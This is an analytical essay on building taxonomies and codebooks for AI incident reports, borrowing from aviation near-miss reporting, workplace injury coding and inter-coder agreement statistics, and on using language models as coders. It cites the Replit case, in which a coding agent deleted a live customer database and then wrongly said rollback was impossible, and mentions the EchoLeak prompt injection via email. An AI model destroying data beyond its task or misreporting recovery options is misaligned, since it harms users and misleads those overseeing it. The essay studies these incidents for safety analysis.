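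Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025), in *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, trained a language model to assign HFACS codes to general aviation accidents. They kept only the codes for unsafe acts and preconditions, reasoning that many of these flights are private and seldom involve organizational factors. Leaving out organizational factors is sensible when the pilot owns the plane, but it would be a poor choice for AI agents, which nearly always have a company behind them.

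### How NASA collects reports from pilots

Accident investigators start work after an accident, but NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also collects reports of flights that nearly had one. The usual example of why such a system is needed is TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974 after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never got the warning.

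The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so from 1976 the reports went to NASA, which has no such power. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can file reports.

NASA keeps the identities of people who report to its Aviation Safety Reporting System confidential, and the FAA may not use their reports to punish them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and was the pilot's first found by the FAA in five years. The FAA can still put the violation on record.

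Analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read the reports. They pass on warnings about urgent hazards and code selected reports for a public database. If something important is unclear, an analyst can call the reporter, but only before NASA removes the identifying details and returns them to the reporter. After that, nobody can trace who wrote the report.

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting records. Each has coded fields for details such as the weather, the phase of flight, the failed component and the human factors involved. One field is for the contributing factors and another is for the primary problem, so an analyst who has to pick a main cause can still record the others. The record also keeps the reporter's narrative, and a separate field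 holds what the reporter said in the callback.

The record that Mascia and colleagues print as an example shows why coded reports should keep their narratives. Its coded fields list a failed flight control computer and a breakdown in communication during the climb. The narrative describes a warning that the slats, movable surfaces on the front of the wing, were out of position during the approach, and mentions neither a computer failure nor a communication problem. Mascia and colleagues' summary of the event doesn't match the narrative either, so the mix-up may well be theirs and not NASA's. Either way, a reader with only the fields would not notice it. The printed codes also omit the most useful clue to the cause, which comes at the end of the narrative: the maintenance log already had two entries about the same fault.

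NASA warns users not to infer how common a problem is from the number of reports. Reporting is voluntary, nobody verifies most of the accounts, and some people have more reason to report than others. For example, filing protects a pilot who may have broken an altitude rule but has no benefit for one who only noticed a confusing runway sign. NASA says the count is only a minimum. If 50 crews report the same confusing sign, it has confused at least 50 crews, and a safety officer can act on that without knowing the true number.

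### Coding what stopped the harm

ASRS analysts can learn from a narrative how a crew avoided an accident, but schemes designed for near misses include this in the coding. One of the best known is the Eindhoven Classification Model, which Tjerk van der Schaaf developed for the chemical industry in the early 1990s. He and others later adapted it for hospitals, including blood transfusion services.

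An analyst first draws a causal tree, with the event at the top and its direct causes underneath. The analyst then adds the causes of each of those causes, and continues down the tree until no more facts are available. The analyst codes only the causes at the bottom of the tree. An event usually has several of these, and each gets its own code.

The medical version has 20 codes. The technical codes cover the design, construction and materials of equipment. The organizational codes cover protocols, how knowledge is passed on, management priorities and culture. The human codes include failing to verify something before acting, to coordinate with colleagues or to monitor a patient, as well as simple slips. Other codes cover factors related to the patient, causes outside the organization's control, and causes that fit no other code.

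Analysts check for a technical cause first, then an organizational one, then a human one. They use this order because people tend to stop looking once they have found someone who made a mistake. When coding AI incidents, people are tempted to stop at "the AI", as MIT's entity field allows, so an AI codebook might need to have them check for a model cause last.

For a near miss, the tree has a second side for recovery. The analyst records how someone noticed and corrected the problem, and whether they did so through a check designed for the purpose (a planned recovery) or through luck or initiative (an unplanned one). In an invented hospital example, a nurse collects a bag of blood meant for another patient with the same surname, which goes on the failure side, and a colleague catches the mistake at the bedside, which goes on the recovery side.

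| Side of the tree | Fact | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | The label prints the surname in large type and the patient number in small type | Technical: design |
| Failure | The ward has no procedure for patients who share a surname | Organizational: protocols |
| Failure | The nurse does not compare the patient numbers | Human: verification |
| Recovery | A second nurse compares them at the bedside, as the rules require | Planned |

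Now suppose the second nurse was absent and the patient noticed the wrong first name on the bag. The failures would be the same and nobody would be hurt, but the recovery would be unplanned. A hospital that finds many such cases has no working defense for unconscious patients.

Recovery codes would also help with cases that the AI Incident Database's rule for near misses leaves unclear, such as when a user clicks "no" after a coding agent asks to delete a database. Coders could include the case and use a recovery field to record that a confirmation prompt and an alert user stopped the deletion. Readers could then filter on that field to exclude cases where built-in safeguards prevented harm.

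Incidents that cause real harm can also include a recovery. Replit's rollback feature, which exists for this purpose, restored Lemkin's records. That part of the recovery was planned, but no designer planned for someone having to try the rollback after the agent had called it impossible. An engineer who saw only the harm code "temporary data loss" would not learn that the safeguard worked, or that the agent's statement could easily have stopped people from using it.

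Near misses alone don't show how well a safeguard works. If a bedside check caught the mistake in 40 near misses, the mistakes it failed to catch will be in the incident records. To judge the check, an analyst has to code incidents and near misses by the same rules and look at them together.

### How new codes broke the injury statistics

Data coded under a scheme also need to stay comparable when the scheme is revised. The Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to a new version of OIICS in 2011 and again in 2023. Each change caused a break in the data series for both deaths and nonfatal injuries, according to the bureau's *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC*.

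The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, issued in 2020 with a draft of the latest revision, lists new codes for technologies such as drones and self-driving vehicles. The revision also gave coders examples of what each code includes and excludes, and rules that link the lists, such as one requiring a concussion to be paired with the brain as the injured body part. The old list for the nature of an injury had separate codes for some conditions depending on whether repeated use or a single event had caused them. When a report left this out, coders could end up with an "unspecified" code even though they knew the condition. The bureau moved that distinction to the event list, so coders can now record the condition without it.

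Other changes moved cases between headings. The old rules had one heading for violence and other injuries by people or animals, but the new heading covers only violent acts. The National Safety Council's *Top Work-related Injury Causes* shows that contact with animals now belongs under "contact incidents", along with contact with another person that was not violent or whose intent is unknown. A cow's kick to a farmhand, for example, was once counted under the same heading as violence and is now a contact incident. A chart that combines the old and new figures could therefore show a fall in violence caused entirely by the change in codes.

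The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first nonfatal figures under the new codes in January 2026, in *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). They cover 2023 and 2024 as a single period, in which the most common events were overexertion and similar events (946,290 cases), contact incidents (860,050), and falls, slips and trips (721,720). The next set, for 2025 and 2026, is due in 2027, according to the Bureau's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses, 2025* (2026). Almost four years after the new codes took effect, the nonfatal series therefore has only one data point, which is too few to show a trend.

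Employers report their total cases, and a few broad types of illness, without using OIICS, so the break did not affect those figures. BLS can still say that the 2.4 million cases of 2025 were the fewest since 2003. These figures can also test a comparison across the break. The National Safety Council warns against comparing the new event counts with earlier years, yet reports that exposure to harmful substances or environments fell from the leading event in 2021–2022 to fourth place, as COVID-19 cases declined. That fall is surely real, because employers' totals for respiratory illness dropped from 365,000 in 2022 to 54,000 in 2024. People who maintain AI taxonomies could preserve some comparisons in the same way, by keeping a few simple fields that they never revise.

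COVID-19 also shows that a careful scheme can be slow to adapt. Respiratory illnesses at work rose from 10,800 in 2019 to 428,700 in 2020, but OIICS had no specific code for the disease until the 2023 data.

### What carries over to AI

Separate lists are the feature of these schemes that is easiest to apply to AI incidents. OIICS coders never have to decide whether a case is "a fracture" or "a fall", because each has its own field. MIT's domain taxonomy forces such choices because it puts uses, harms and system properties on one list. A scheme for AI agents could have one list for what the agent did, one for the harm, one for the tool or permission it used to do the harm, and one for the recovery. Each idea needs to stay on one list, preferably the same one for years.

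Prompted narratives carry over as well, and they cost almost nothing. A form for people who report AI incidents could borrow the survey's method of a narrow question with an example of a good answer:

- **What was the system supposed to do, and what could it read or change?** "Editing a draft of our app; could also write to the live customer database."
- **What did it do?** "Ran a command that deleted the customer table". "Malfunctioned" is too vague.
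- **What was lost or damaged, whose was it, and for how long?** "About 2,400 customer records, for a day."
- **Which action or output directly did the harm?** "The delete command." Write "unknown" if you don't know.
- **What stopped or limited the harm?** "We restored the database from an earlier saved state."

A user could answer all five questions without technical training, but the answers would still mostly describe the mechanism, as they do in the injury survey. To capture the causes behind it, coders must be able to record several factors per event and be prompted to look beyond the agent. A useful question from HFACS for the Replit case is whether anyone at the company already knew that drafts could write to live data and did not fix it. The answer isn't in any of the accounts, so the code is "not stated", but an investigator with access to the company would know to ask.

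The lowest levels of HFACS apply poorly to AI incidents. They separate errors from violations by whether a pilot willfully disregarded a rule, and outsiders can't establish anything like that for the Replit agent. The categories for mental states are riskier still, because a coder who reads that the agent "panicked" will be tempted to code it as an "adverse mental state".

Callbacks to the user and the vendor would fill many of the gaps in AI narratives. The user may still have the session and know the permissions, and the vendor may have the logs. A model's later account of its own actions is much weaker evidence than a pilot's recollection of why a decision made sense, which can be mistaken but comes from someone who was there and remembers. As with ASRS, the calls have to come early, in this case before the vendor deletes the logs.

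Protection for reporters is harder to copy. The FAA can offer pilots a waiver of penalties because it controls their licenses. Most users who report an AI failure have no penalty to fear, so they don't need a waiver. The engineers and companies who know the causes fear lawsuits, bad publicity or losing their jobs, and no AI regulator can waive those. Confidentiality would help them somewhat, especially if a body with no power to punish received the reports, as NASA does in aviation. But a report about a well-known product can be hard to disguise, because a description detailed enough to explain the cause may also identify the company.

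Rapid change is a much bigger problem for AI incident taxonomies than it was for the older schemes. Falls from ladders happen much as they did in 1972, yet BLS still needed two major revisions of its scheme in 12 years. AI agents acquire new tools and permissions within months, so if every revision of their taxonomies broke the data series, there would never be a trend to report.

Yet AI incident collections are easier to recode because they are small. BLS would have to recode several hundred thousand descriptions for every two or three years of history. The AI Incident Database has around 1,600 incidents, few enough to recode from the start whenever the categories change, as long as the narratives are kept. Even in injury reporting, old narratives can be given new codes. The National Demolition Association's *OSHA Releases 2023 Injury and Illness Data with Standardized Codes* (2025) describes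 how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, applied OIICS for the first time to the free text in employers' 2023 injury records. The employers had not chosen any of the codes when they wrote those accounts.

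## Writing the codebook and testing whether coders agree

Giving old narratives new codes produces comparable data only if two coders who read the same narrative would choose the same code. The usual procedure for writing and testing a codebook that achieves this is:

1. Define each code and add boundary cases.
2. Have at least two people code a pilot sample without seeing each other's answers.
3. Measure their agreement on each code.
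4. Discuss the disagreements and revise the rules.
5. Code fresh reports independently and measure agreement again.
6. Adjudicate, which means settling the remaining disagreements, and record the results as consensus labels.

### What to write for each code

In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a study of Korean psychiatrists' experiences, each code has a label, a definition, criteria for what to include and exclude, and example quotations. A codebook for incidents can use the same parts, plus a rule for missing information. An entry for the main known cause of the Replit deletion might look like this:

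| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | Unneeded access to live data |
| Definition | The agent could change or delete live data, although its task did not require this |
| "Yes" | A passage establishes both the access and the task |
| "No" | A passage establishes that the agent had no such access, or that its task required it |
| "Not stated" | Anything else |
| Boundary case | An agent edits a draft that shares a database with the live app: "yes" |
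| Boundary case | An agent told to remove old customer records removes current ones too: "no", because the task required access |
| Boundary case | An agent finds a password in a file and uses it to reach live data: "yes", even though nobody meant to grant access |

Boundary cases deserve the most space in the codebook, because coders seldom disagree about clear ones. Kumar and colleagues use them to define levels of agent autonomy. Coders judge autonomy by the authority the agent exercised in the event, regardless of how the product is marketed. EchoLeak is coded "assistant" because Copilot fetched the malicious email while answering a user's request. The Replit deletion is "semi-autonomous" because the agent ran several commands without approval for each, but within a task that Lemkin had set. A bot that kept choosing and publishing posts without human review is "fully autonomous".

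Codes for causes also need rules about evidence. For *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026), three aviation specialists coded accident narratives from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They had to copy out the passage behind each code, and could not use outside knowledge or the NTSB's separate statement of the probable cause. They could not code a condition as contributing just because the narrative mentioned it or because it came before the accident, and they could not code damage from the crash itself as a technical factor. An AI codebook needs similar rules so that coders don't, for example, treat the Replit agent's later statement about rollback as a cause of the deletion.

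### Several causes, missing facts and doubtful codes

Some codebooks allow only one cause per incident, so they need a rule for choosing it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in the systems that run AI models for customers, and used the cause that appeared first in the incident summary if there were several. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and recorded the failure closest to the harm.

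Both rules help coders agree, but they can discard the cause that an engineer most needs to know. The first rule makes the code depend on how someone wrote the summary. Under the second, a coder would record the Replit agent's delete command and omit the shared database. One of Jiao and colleagues' examples has the same problem. A weapons detection system at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The primary code is the system's unreliability. Jiao and colleagues mention in the accompanying text that nobody had to confirm the alarm before police responded, but they don't count contributing failures, so a reader can't find out how often that step was missing.

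Coders should answer "yes", "no" or "not stated" for every factor. If a main cause is needed, it should go in a separate field. Kumar and colleagues similarly allow more than one code per record when they match records to a standard list of ten agent risks. Of the 451 records the list covers, 350 have more than one code, so a single choice would have lost information about most of them.

Coders need evidence to enter a "no", just as they do to enter a "yes". When a source didn't mention safeguards, Kumar and colleagues coded them as unknown. How safeguards performed was unknown in 390 of 487 records, so they decided not to analyze that question. If they had entered "no" instead, four fifths of the agents would have appeared to lack a working safeguard.

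Confidence should have its own field, which coders can use when a passage could mean two things. If no passage supports a cause, coders should record "not stated" rather than a plausible cause with low confidence. This is stricter than GMF, which lets coders record a probable cause as "potential".

Marking codes as doubtful lets researchers test how much a result depends on them. Kumar and colleagues found realized harm in 33% of the records in which the agent itself acted. The figure was 32% when they left out the records whose agency they had marked as debatable. When they reassigned the debatable records to make the figure as low and as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

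### From pilot to consensus label

A pilot should include the kinds of report coders will see later. Nanyonga and colleagues used 30 narratives, ten each of short, medium and long, and kept them out of the 300 they later analyzed. The pilot in the psychiatry study also tested whether neighboring codes overlapped and whether coders could handle very brief answers consistently. The second test is also useful for incident reports that give little detail. Coders need new reports to test revised rules, because they will remember how they coded the old ones.

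Some projects also test the coders. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, required each of its 32 annotators to score at least 95% on 100 practice items, and all of them passed. Passing such a test shows that coders have learned the intended answers, but not that the rules settle cases nobody foresaw.

A random sample of reports may contain too few examples of a rare cause to test whether coders agree on it. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which used language models as coders, the main category applied to only 5.7% of posts, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about six examples. The researchers instead drew 50 posts that the first model had placed in the category and 50 that it had not. They warn that the resulting agreement figure applies to this artificial mix, not the whole collection.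 Incident coders could measure overall agreement on a random sample, then add likely examples of each rare cause. If they choose all of these from one coder's "yes" answers, they will rarely see the cases that one coder missed.

Each coder's original answers need to be correctly recorded and saved before the discussion starts. Nanyonga and colleagues could measure agreement on only 232 of their 300 narratives. Of the other 68, 57 had the wrong case number on the third reviewer's answers, ten had several versions, and one was invalid. All three reviewers later approved the final codes for all 300, but this shows only that they accepted the outcome of the discussion.

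Adjudicators need a default for cases that discussion doesn't settle. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which scores papers from 0 to 2, gives the lower score unless a paper contains explicit evidence for the higher one. For causes, the natural default is "not stated". The paper's codebook also requires a short written reason for every score, which lets an adjudicator tell whether a coder misread a passage or the rules have a gap.

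### How kappa corrects for chance

As with the long list of military HFACS codes, simple percentage agreement gives coders credit for answering "no" to a rare factor, which they could do without reading the reports. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement for a category is the share of reports that one coder put in it multiplied by the share that the other coder did. The total chance agreement is the sum of these results for all categories.

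Suppose two coders read 100 reports and record whether each mentions a particular factor:

| | Coder B: present | Coder B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: present | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Coder A: absent | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 92 of the 100 reports, so the observed agreement is 0.92. By chance they would both answer "present" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of cases and "absent" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836, for a total chance agreement of 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

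If the factor had been common, with both coders marking it present in 46 reports and absent in 46, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would have been 0.84. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* makes the same comparison with eye examinations. In both examples the examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, but kappa was 0.18 when nearly all the answers they agreed on were "yes" and 0.77 when those answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no".

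Statisticians call this a paradox, and some prefer an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of rarity, which would be 0.84 for the 100 reports. But the low kappa is a useful warning here, because the coders agreed on only two of the ten reports in which at least one of them saw the factor. Someone studying that factor will read those ten reports and have little interest in the other 90. The simplest solution is to publish the whole table, so that readers can see both the high overall agreement and the frequent disagreement about those ten reports.

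Kappa is also unstable when a factor is rare. If coder B had changed one "absent" to match coder A's "present", kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. If the coders had agreed on 92 "absent" answers and no "present" ones, kappa would have been slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case with high agreement and a kappa below zero.

### Ordered scales and "not stated"

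On a scale such as minor, serious and severe, confusing minor with severe is a worse error than confusing minor with serious. Weighted kappa uses the same formula but gives partial credit when two coders' ratings are close, in both the observed and the chance agreement. On a three-point scale, ratings one step apart get half credit under linear weights and three-quarters credit under quadratic weights, while ratings two steps apart get none under either.

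The choice of weights can change the result considerably. Suppose two coders rate the same 100 incidents, and each rates 50 as minor, 35 as serious and 15 as severe. They agree on 70 and are one step apart on the other 30. Plain kappa is 0.50, linear weighted kappa is 0.60 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.72. Researchers should therefore name the weights and ideally give the raw counts too. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) reports that pairs of annotators gave the same rating 85.4% of the time and were within one point 96.2% of the time, so readers can see that most disagreements were small.

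"Not stated" can't be ranked on such a scale. *Protection Is Not One Event* leaves "not reported" answers out of its weighted kappa but includes them in its plain agreement figures. Leaving them out is reasonable, but a weighted kappa alone would then not count disagreements about whether the text contained the information.

High agreement can also come mostly from cases that neither coder could classify. In *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026), two language models coded 20 incidents from automated software development by which layer of the system the fix belonged to. They agreed on 19, with a kappa of 0.91, but in 13 of those both answered "indeterminate". Recognizing gaps in the evidence is a skill, but the other six agreements are too few to show that the models can tell the layers apart.

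### Why aviation reviewers agreed on absence

The NTSB narratives show the effect of rarity in real data. For each category, Nanyonga and colleagues checked whether each of the three reviewers had entered anything, then calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more coders.

| Category | All three agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 94.4% | 0.052 |
| Contributing factor | 94.8% | 0.059 |
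| Technical factor | 91.4% | 0.858 |
| Human factor | 83.6% | 0.772 |
| Environmental factor | 59.5% | 0.456 |
| Any causal link between entries | 65.1% | 0.519 |

In 220 of the 232 narratives, none of the three reviewers entered a contributing factor. They were split on the other 12, and the published figures imply that in 11 of those only one reviewer entered one. The 94.8% agreement is therefore entirely agreement that a contributing factor was absent. The "event" category has the opposite imbalance, since nearly every accident narrative describes an event.

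Rarity makes each disagreement lower kappa more, but it doesn't cause the disagreements. If all three reviewers had picked the same 12 narratives, kappa would have been 1. The category's definition is a likely cause. Nanyonga and colleagues defined a contributing factor as a contributory circumstance that no other category fits better, so a reviewer who thinks a gust of wind contributed to a crash should enter an environmental factor. To use "contributing factor" correctly, a reviewer has to rule out seven other categories first, and uncertainty about any of them makes this one uncertain too.

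The name "contributing factor" is also misleading. The final codes for the 300 narratives include nine contributing factors, compared with 394 environmental, 212 human and 154 technical factors. Someone who counted only that field would conclude that aviation accidents hardly ever have contributing factors. A codebook should call a leftover category "other" and have coders record separately whether each factor contributed.

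"Technical factor" covers aircraft parts and systems that the narrative explicitly describes, which are easier to recognize. The figures also imply that reviewers found one in a little over a quarter of narratives, often enough for agreement on presence to affect kappa. However, 0.858 measures agreement only on whether a narrative contained a technical factor, not on which one. If one reviewer had entered a cracked cylinder and another a faulty fuel gauge, they would still count as agreeing.

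### What high figures from small samples show

Ranganathan and colleagues followed a procedure close to the one above and report a kappa of 0.89. Two people labeled about a fifth of the 156 incidents with a draft rulebook, settled their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labeled about 31 incidents each. To test agreement, the team drew 31 incidents from across the five batches and labeled them again independently. The kappa is based on only those 31 incidents, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.75 to 1.00.

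The task was also much easier than coding news stories. The engineers chose among four broad categories: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. They had postmortems, logs and dashboards, and could check entries with colleagues. The rule about taking the first cause in the summary settled many of the hard cases. Only six of the 156 incidents were operational failures, so a sample of 31 would contain about one, too few to test that category.

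The agreement score of 0.89 is good evidence that engineers with internal records can consistently say which part of a system failed, but it doesn't show that they can agree on why. For example, the most common problem in the largest category was a timeout, which can have several causes.

Bajaj (2026) reports a kappa of 1.00 in *Evaluation Blindness*, where a machine learning engineer labeled 20 incidents without seeing Bajaj's labels and matched every one. That result is still compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 83%, by the method *Beyond the Agent Harness* uses for its own perfect scores. The 20 incidents covered only five of the six classes, because Bajaj had no real incident for the sixth. The engineer may also have known some of the incidents already, because Bajaj's collection includes famous cases, such as the lawyer who cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented.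 Bajaj discloses that the engineer had written a paper on similar failures, which Bajaj cites, and two specialists who think about failures in similar ways will probably agree more often than two strangers would.

Some of the labels the coders agreed on also don't describe causes. The engineer noted that invented legal citations could be coded as a model failure, based on the mechanism, or as a compliance failure, based on the consequence. Both coders chose compliance failure, so a count of that class mixes harms with causes.

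Jiao and colleagues provide a more realistic guide for people who code public reports. Two coders labeled the incidents independently, and the researchers measured agreement on a random 150 before any discussion. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle missing answers and changing pairs of coders. Alpha was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. By a common convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values from 0.67 to 0.80 support tentative ones, so the researchers treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

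Their coders had the most trouble distinguishing failures to comply with regulation from violations of contextual norms, such as offering a chatbot unsuited to children in an app that many children use. Those two codes cover 625 of the 1,331 incidents. But both belong to a broader group of deployment failures, so confusing them doesn't change that group's total of 779. Readers can therefore trust the broad totals more than the ranking of individual failure modes.

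### Why a second look does not measure agreement

A reviewer who can see the first coder's label judges whether it is acceptable instead of coding from scratch, and more than one label may be acceptable. For the Replit deletion, a reviewer might accept either "failed safeguard" or "missing safeguard", whichever the first coder had chosen. Two people coding independently could easily have chosen different ones. Counting the reviewer's approvals as agreement would therefore exaggerate how well the rules work.

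Kumar and colleagues publish no agreement figure because their second reviewer checked the existing labels rather than coding the reports independently. The check was still worthwhile because it can catch slips and missing codes. To measure agreement as well, they would need a second coder to label a sample without seeing the existing labels.

Poor records can create the same problem even when coders work independently. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, two coders worked separately on 824 papers and agreed 89.8% of the time on the main field, with a kappa of 0.87. But the researchers reconstructed some of the original answers from a log of disagreements. When the log had no entry for a paper, they assumed that both coders had chosen the consensus label, so any unlogged disagreement was counted as agreement.

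### Coders can agree on the wrong cause

Kappa measures how well coders agree with each other, so a high kappa doesn't show that their codes are correct. Two coders who both enter "panic" for the Replit deletion agree perfectly, but both are relying on the agent's own account. Coders can also agree on a wrong code because they share a mistaken assumption from their training or follow a rule that always leads to the same wrong answer.

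When two coders choose categories that exclude each other, at least one of them must be wrong. A low kappa therefore shows that many of the codes are wrong or that the categories are unclear, but a high kappa does not show that the codes are right.

Checking whether a cause is correct requires evidence that the coders didn't use. The NTSB's statements of probable cause, which Nanyonga and colleagues withheld from their reviewers, could serve as a partial check. But the NTSB also wrote the narratives, so a match would mainly show that the reviewers had understood them. For AI incidents, researchers could code the early press coverage, then compare the codes with a later postmortem, court record or session log. Few incidents have such records, but even 20 comparisons could reveal which causes press reports tend to get wrong. Postmortems can be wrong too. Ranganathan and colleagues warn that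 theirs may contain gaps, so they compared them with other sources and timelines.

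## Using a language model to code reports

Few projects can pay people to code thousands of reports, or to recode them all whenever the categories change. A language model can do both cheaply, but checking whether its codes are right is harder. In *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*, Chen, Do and colleagues (2024) prompted language models to sort AI incidents into types such as discrimination and disinformation. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the tool that assigns MIT's codes to incidents in the AI Incident Database.

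### The pipeline

1. Give the model the narrative and tell it to use nothing else.
2. Put the codebook in the prompt, including the boundary cases.
3. Ask for one field, or a few related fields, at a time.
4. Require a word-for-word quotation for each code, and have a program check that the quotation is in the narrative.
5. Allow "not stated", and require it when no passage supports another answer.
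6. Run the same prompt several times.
7. Send reports with doubtful or conflicting codes to a person.
8. Compare the codes with people's codes for a held-out sample, meaning reports that nobody used to write or revise the prompt.

A model given SaaStr's account of the Replit deletion and the codebook entry for "unneeded access to live data" should answer "yes" and quote the passage about the shared database. When asked why the agent issued the command, it should answer "not stated".

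A model told to use only the narrative may still draw on what it learned about a famous incident in training. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (Bharati, Khatri and Bharati, 2026) points out that a prompt can't switch such knowledge off. Having the model support each code with a quotation helps, because a program can reject any quotation that isn't in the narrative. People still have to check a sample, since a genuine quotation may not support the code. A report on an attack such as EchoLeak might reproduce the attacker's hidden instructions, so the prompt should tell the model to treat the whole narrative as material to code and never to follow instructions in it.

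Written rules seem to matter more than examples. Krifors, Beskow and colleagues (2026), in *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model*, had OpenAI's o4-mini decide whether Swedish medical incident reports concerned medication errors. When the prompt contained examples of earlier manual codes, the model agreed with such codes only about half the time, because the people who assigned them had been inconsistent. Agreement was 67% with no examples or detailed rules, and about 75% with explicit rules. Adding rules of thumb that experienced pharmacists used but had never written down left agreement at 75%, but in several of the remaining disagreements the model had arguably followed the guidelines better than the people had.

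Some codebooks have hundreds of codes. In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), software retrieves likely entries from the official index of occupations, and a language model then chooses among them.

Mylius's tool makes two calls to a Claude Sonnet model. The first summarizes the incident, lists the harms and assigns MIT's codes. The second rates the severity of the harms from structured information about them, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong codes. But the second call inherits mistakes from the first. If the first listed Lemkin's records as permanently lost, the second could not correct this. Asking for every field in one call is cheaper, but a single misreading can then affect all the codes. Separate calls that each include the original narrative seem safer for coding causes.

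### Testing whether a model can leave a field open

A model can reach the right answer without finding the evidence for it. In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 models judge whether Minnesota's rules require a hospital to report an event. They generated 5,074 test reports from real incidents and a human-checked breakdown of the rules, so they knew the intended answer to each. GPT-5.5 gave the right verdict 94.6% of the time but scored only 74.3 out of 100 for citing the right rules.

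In 257 of the reports, the facts were complete but the rules didn't settle whether the case was reportable, so the right answer was "uncertain". GPT-5 was right about 97.0% of the ordinary complete reports but only 7.8% of these 257, and it called 72.4% of the 257 reportable. The best model, GPT-5.5, was right about 66.5% of them. Han and colleagues also removed decisive facts from some reports and let the models ask for them. GPT-5.5 asked nothing in 16% of these cases. Incident coders could copy this test by deleting the key sentence from some narratives and counting how often the model still enters a cause.

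Some prompts practically instruct a model to guess. *Large Language Models for Injury Surveillance* (2025) asks whether human, equipment and environmental factors contributed to e-bike accidents. In one example, a nine-year-old lost control riding down a hill and hit a car. The answers given are "yes" for human factors and "no" for the other two. But the narrative doesn't mention the state of the brakes or the road, and the hill may have contributed.

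Bharati and colleagues did let models answer "unknown", and their results show how an agreement score can penalize caution. They gave six models the police narratives of 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas and compared the models' codes with the state's official records. The table compares GPT-5.5 (High), which had the highest overall agreement, with a rule that always enters the most common official code.

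| Field | GPT-5.5 (High) | Always the most common code |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian or cyclist involved | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| Manner of crash | 78.8% | 54.5% |
| Type of intersection | 44.3% | 80.2% |
| Work zone | 8.8% | 97.9% |
| Road surface | 1.2% | 83.9% |
| Light | 0.6% | 55.3% |

The low scores come mainly from "unknown" answers. The narratives average 35 words, while the officials who coded the crashes had the full police reports. Bharati and colleagues didn't check which facts each narrative contained, but a 35-word account of a fatal crash could easily leave out the lighting conditions. A coder could raise the scores by telling the model to enter "dry road" and "no work zone" every time, but that would make the codes worthless.

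GPT-5.5 (High) assigned a code for 43% of the values, and 88.7% of those codes matched the official record. Claude Fable 5 assigned codes for only 29%, of which 94.5% matched. A study should publish both the share of values coded and the share of codes that matched, because a model can get a higher match rate by coding only the easy cases. It should also publish them for each field, since results differed more between fields than between models. A simple baseline is useful too, because a crude set of keyword rules had a kappa of 0.264 across all six fields, nearly as high as the best model's 0.275.

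### MIT's pilot with ten incidents

The most direct test on AI incidents is MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). MIT chose ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one from each of MIT's seven risk domains and one more from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the original reports and coded them independently, following the same instructions as the models and using no outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one set of labels.

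MIT compared eight models against these labels: four Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Kimi K2.5, and GPT 5.2. The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time. The human baseline was the agreement between the two reviewers before their discussion. MIT measured agreement on the two ordered scales with quadratic weighted kappa.

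| Taxonomy | Ratings per incident | Results with the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | 10 | Human kappa 0.31; several models matched or exceeded it |
| EU AI Act risk level | 1 | Human kappa 0.56; four models scored below zero, worse than chance |
| Causal | 3 | Every model comfortably above the human baseline |
| Domain | 1 | Most models near the baseline |
| Subdomain | 1 | Some models below the baseline by about one incident |

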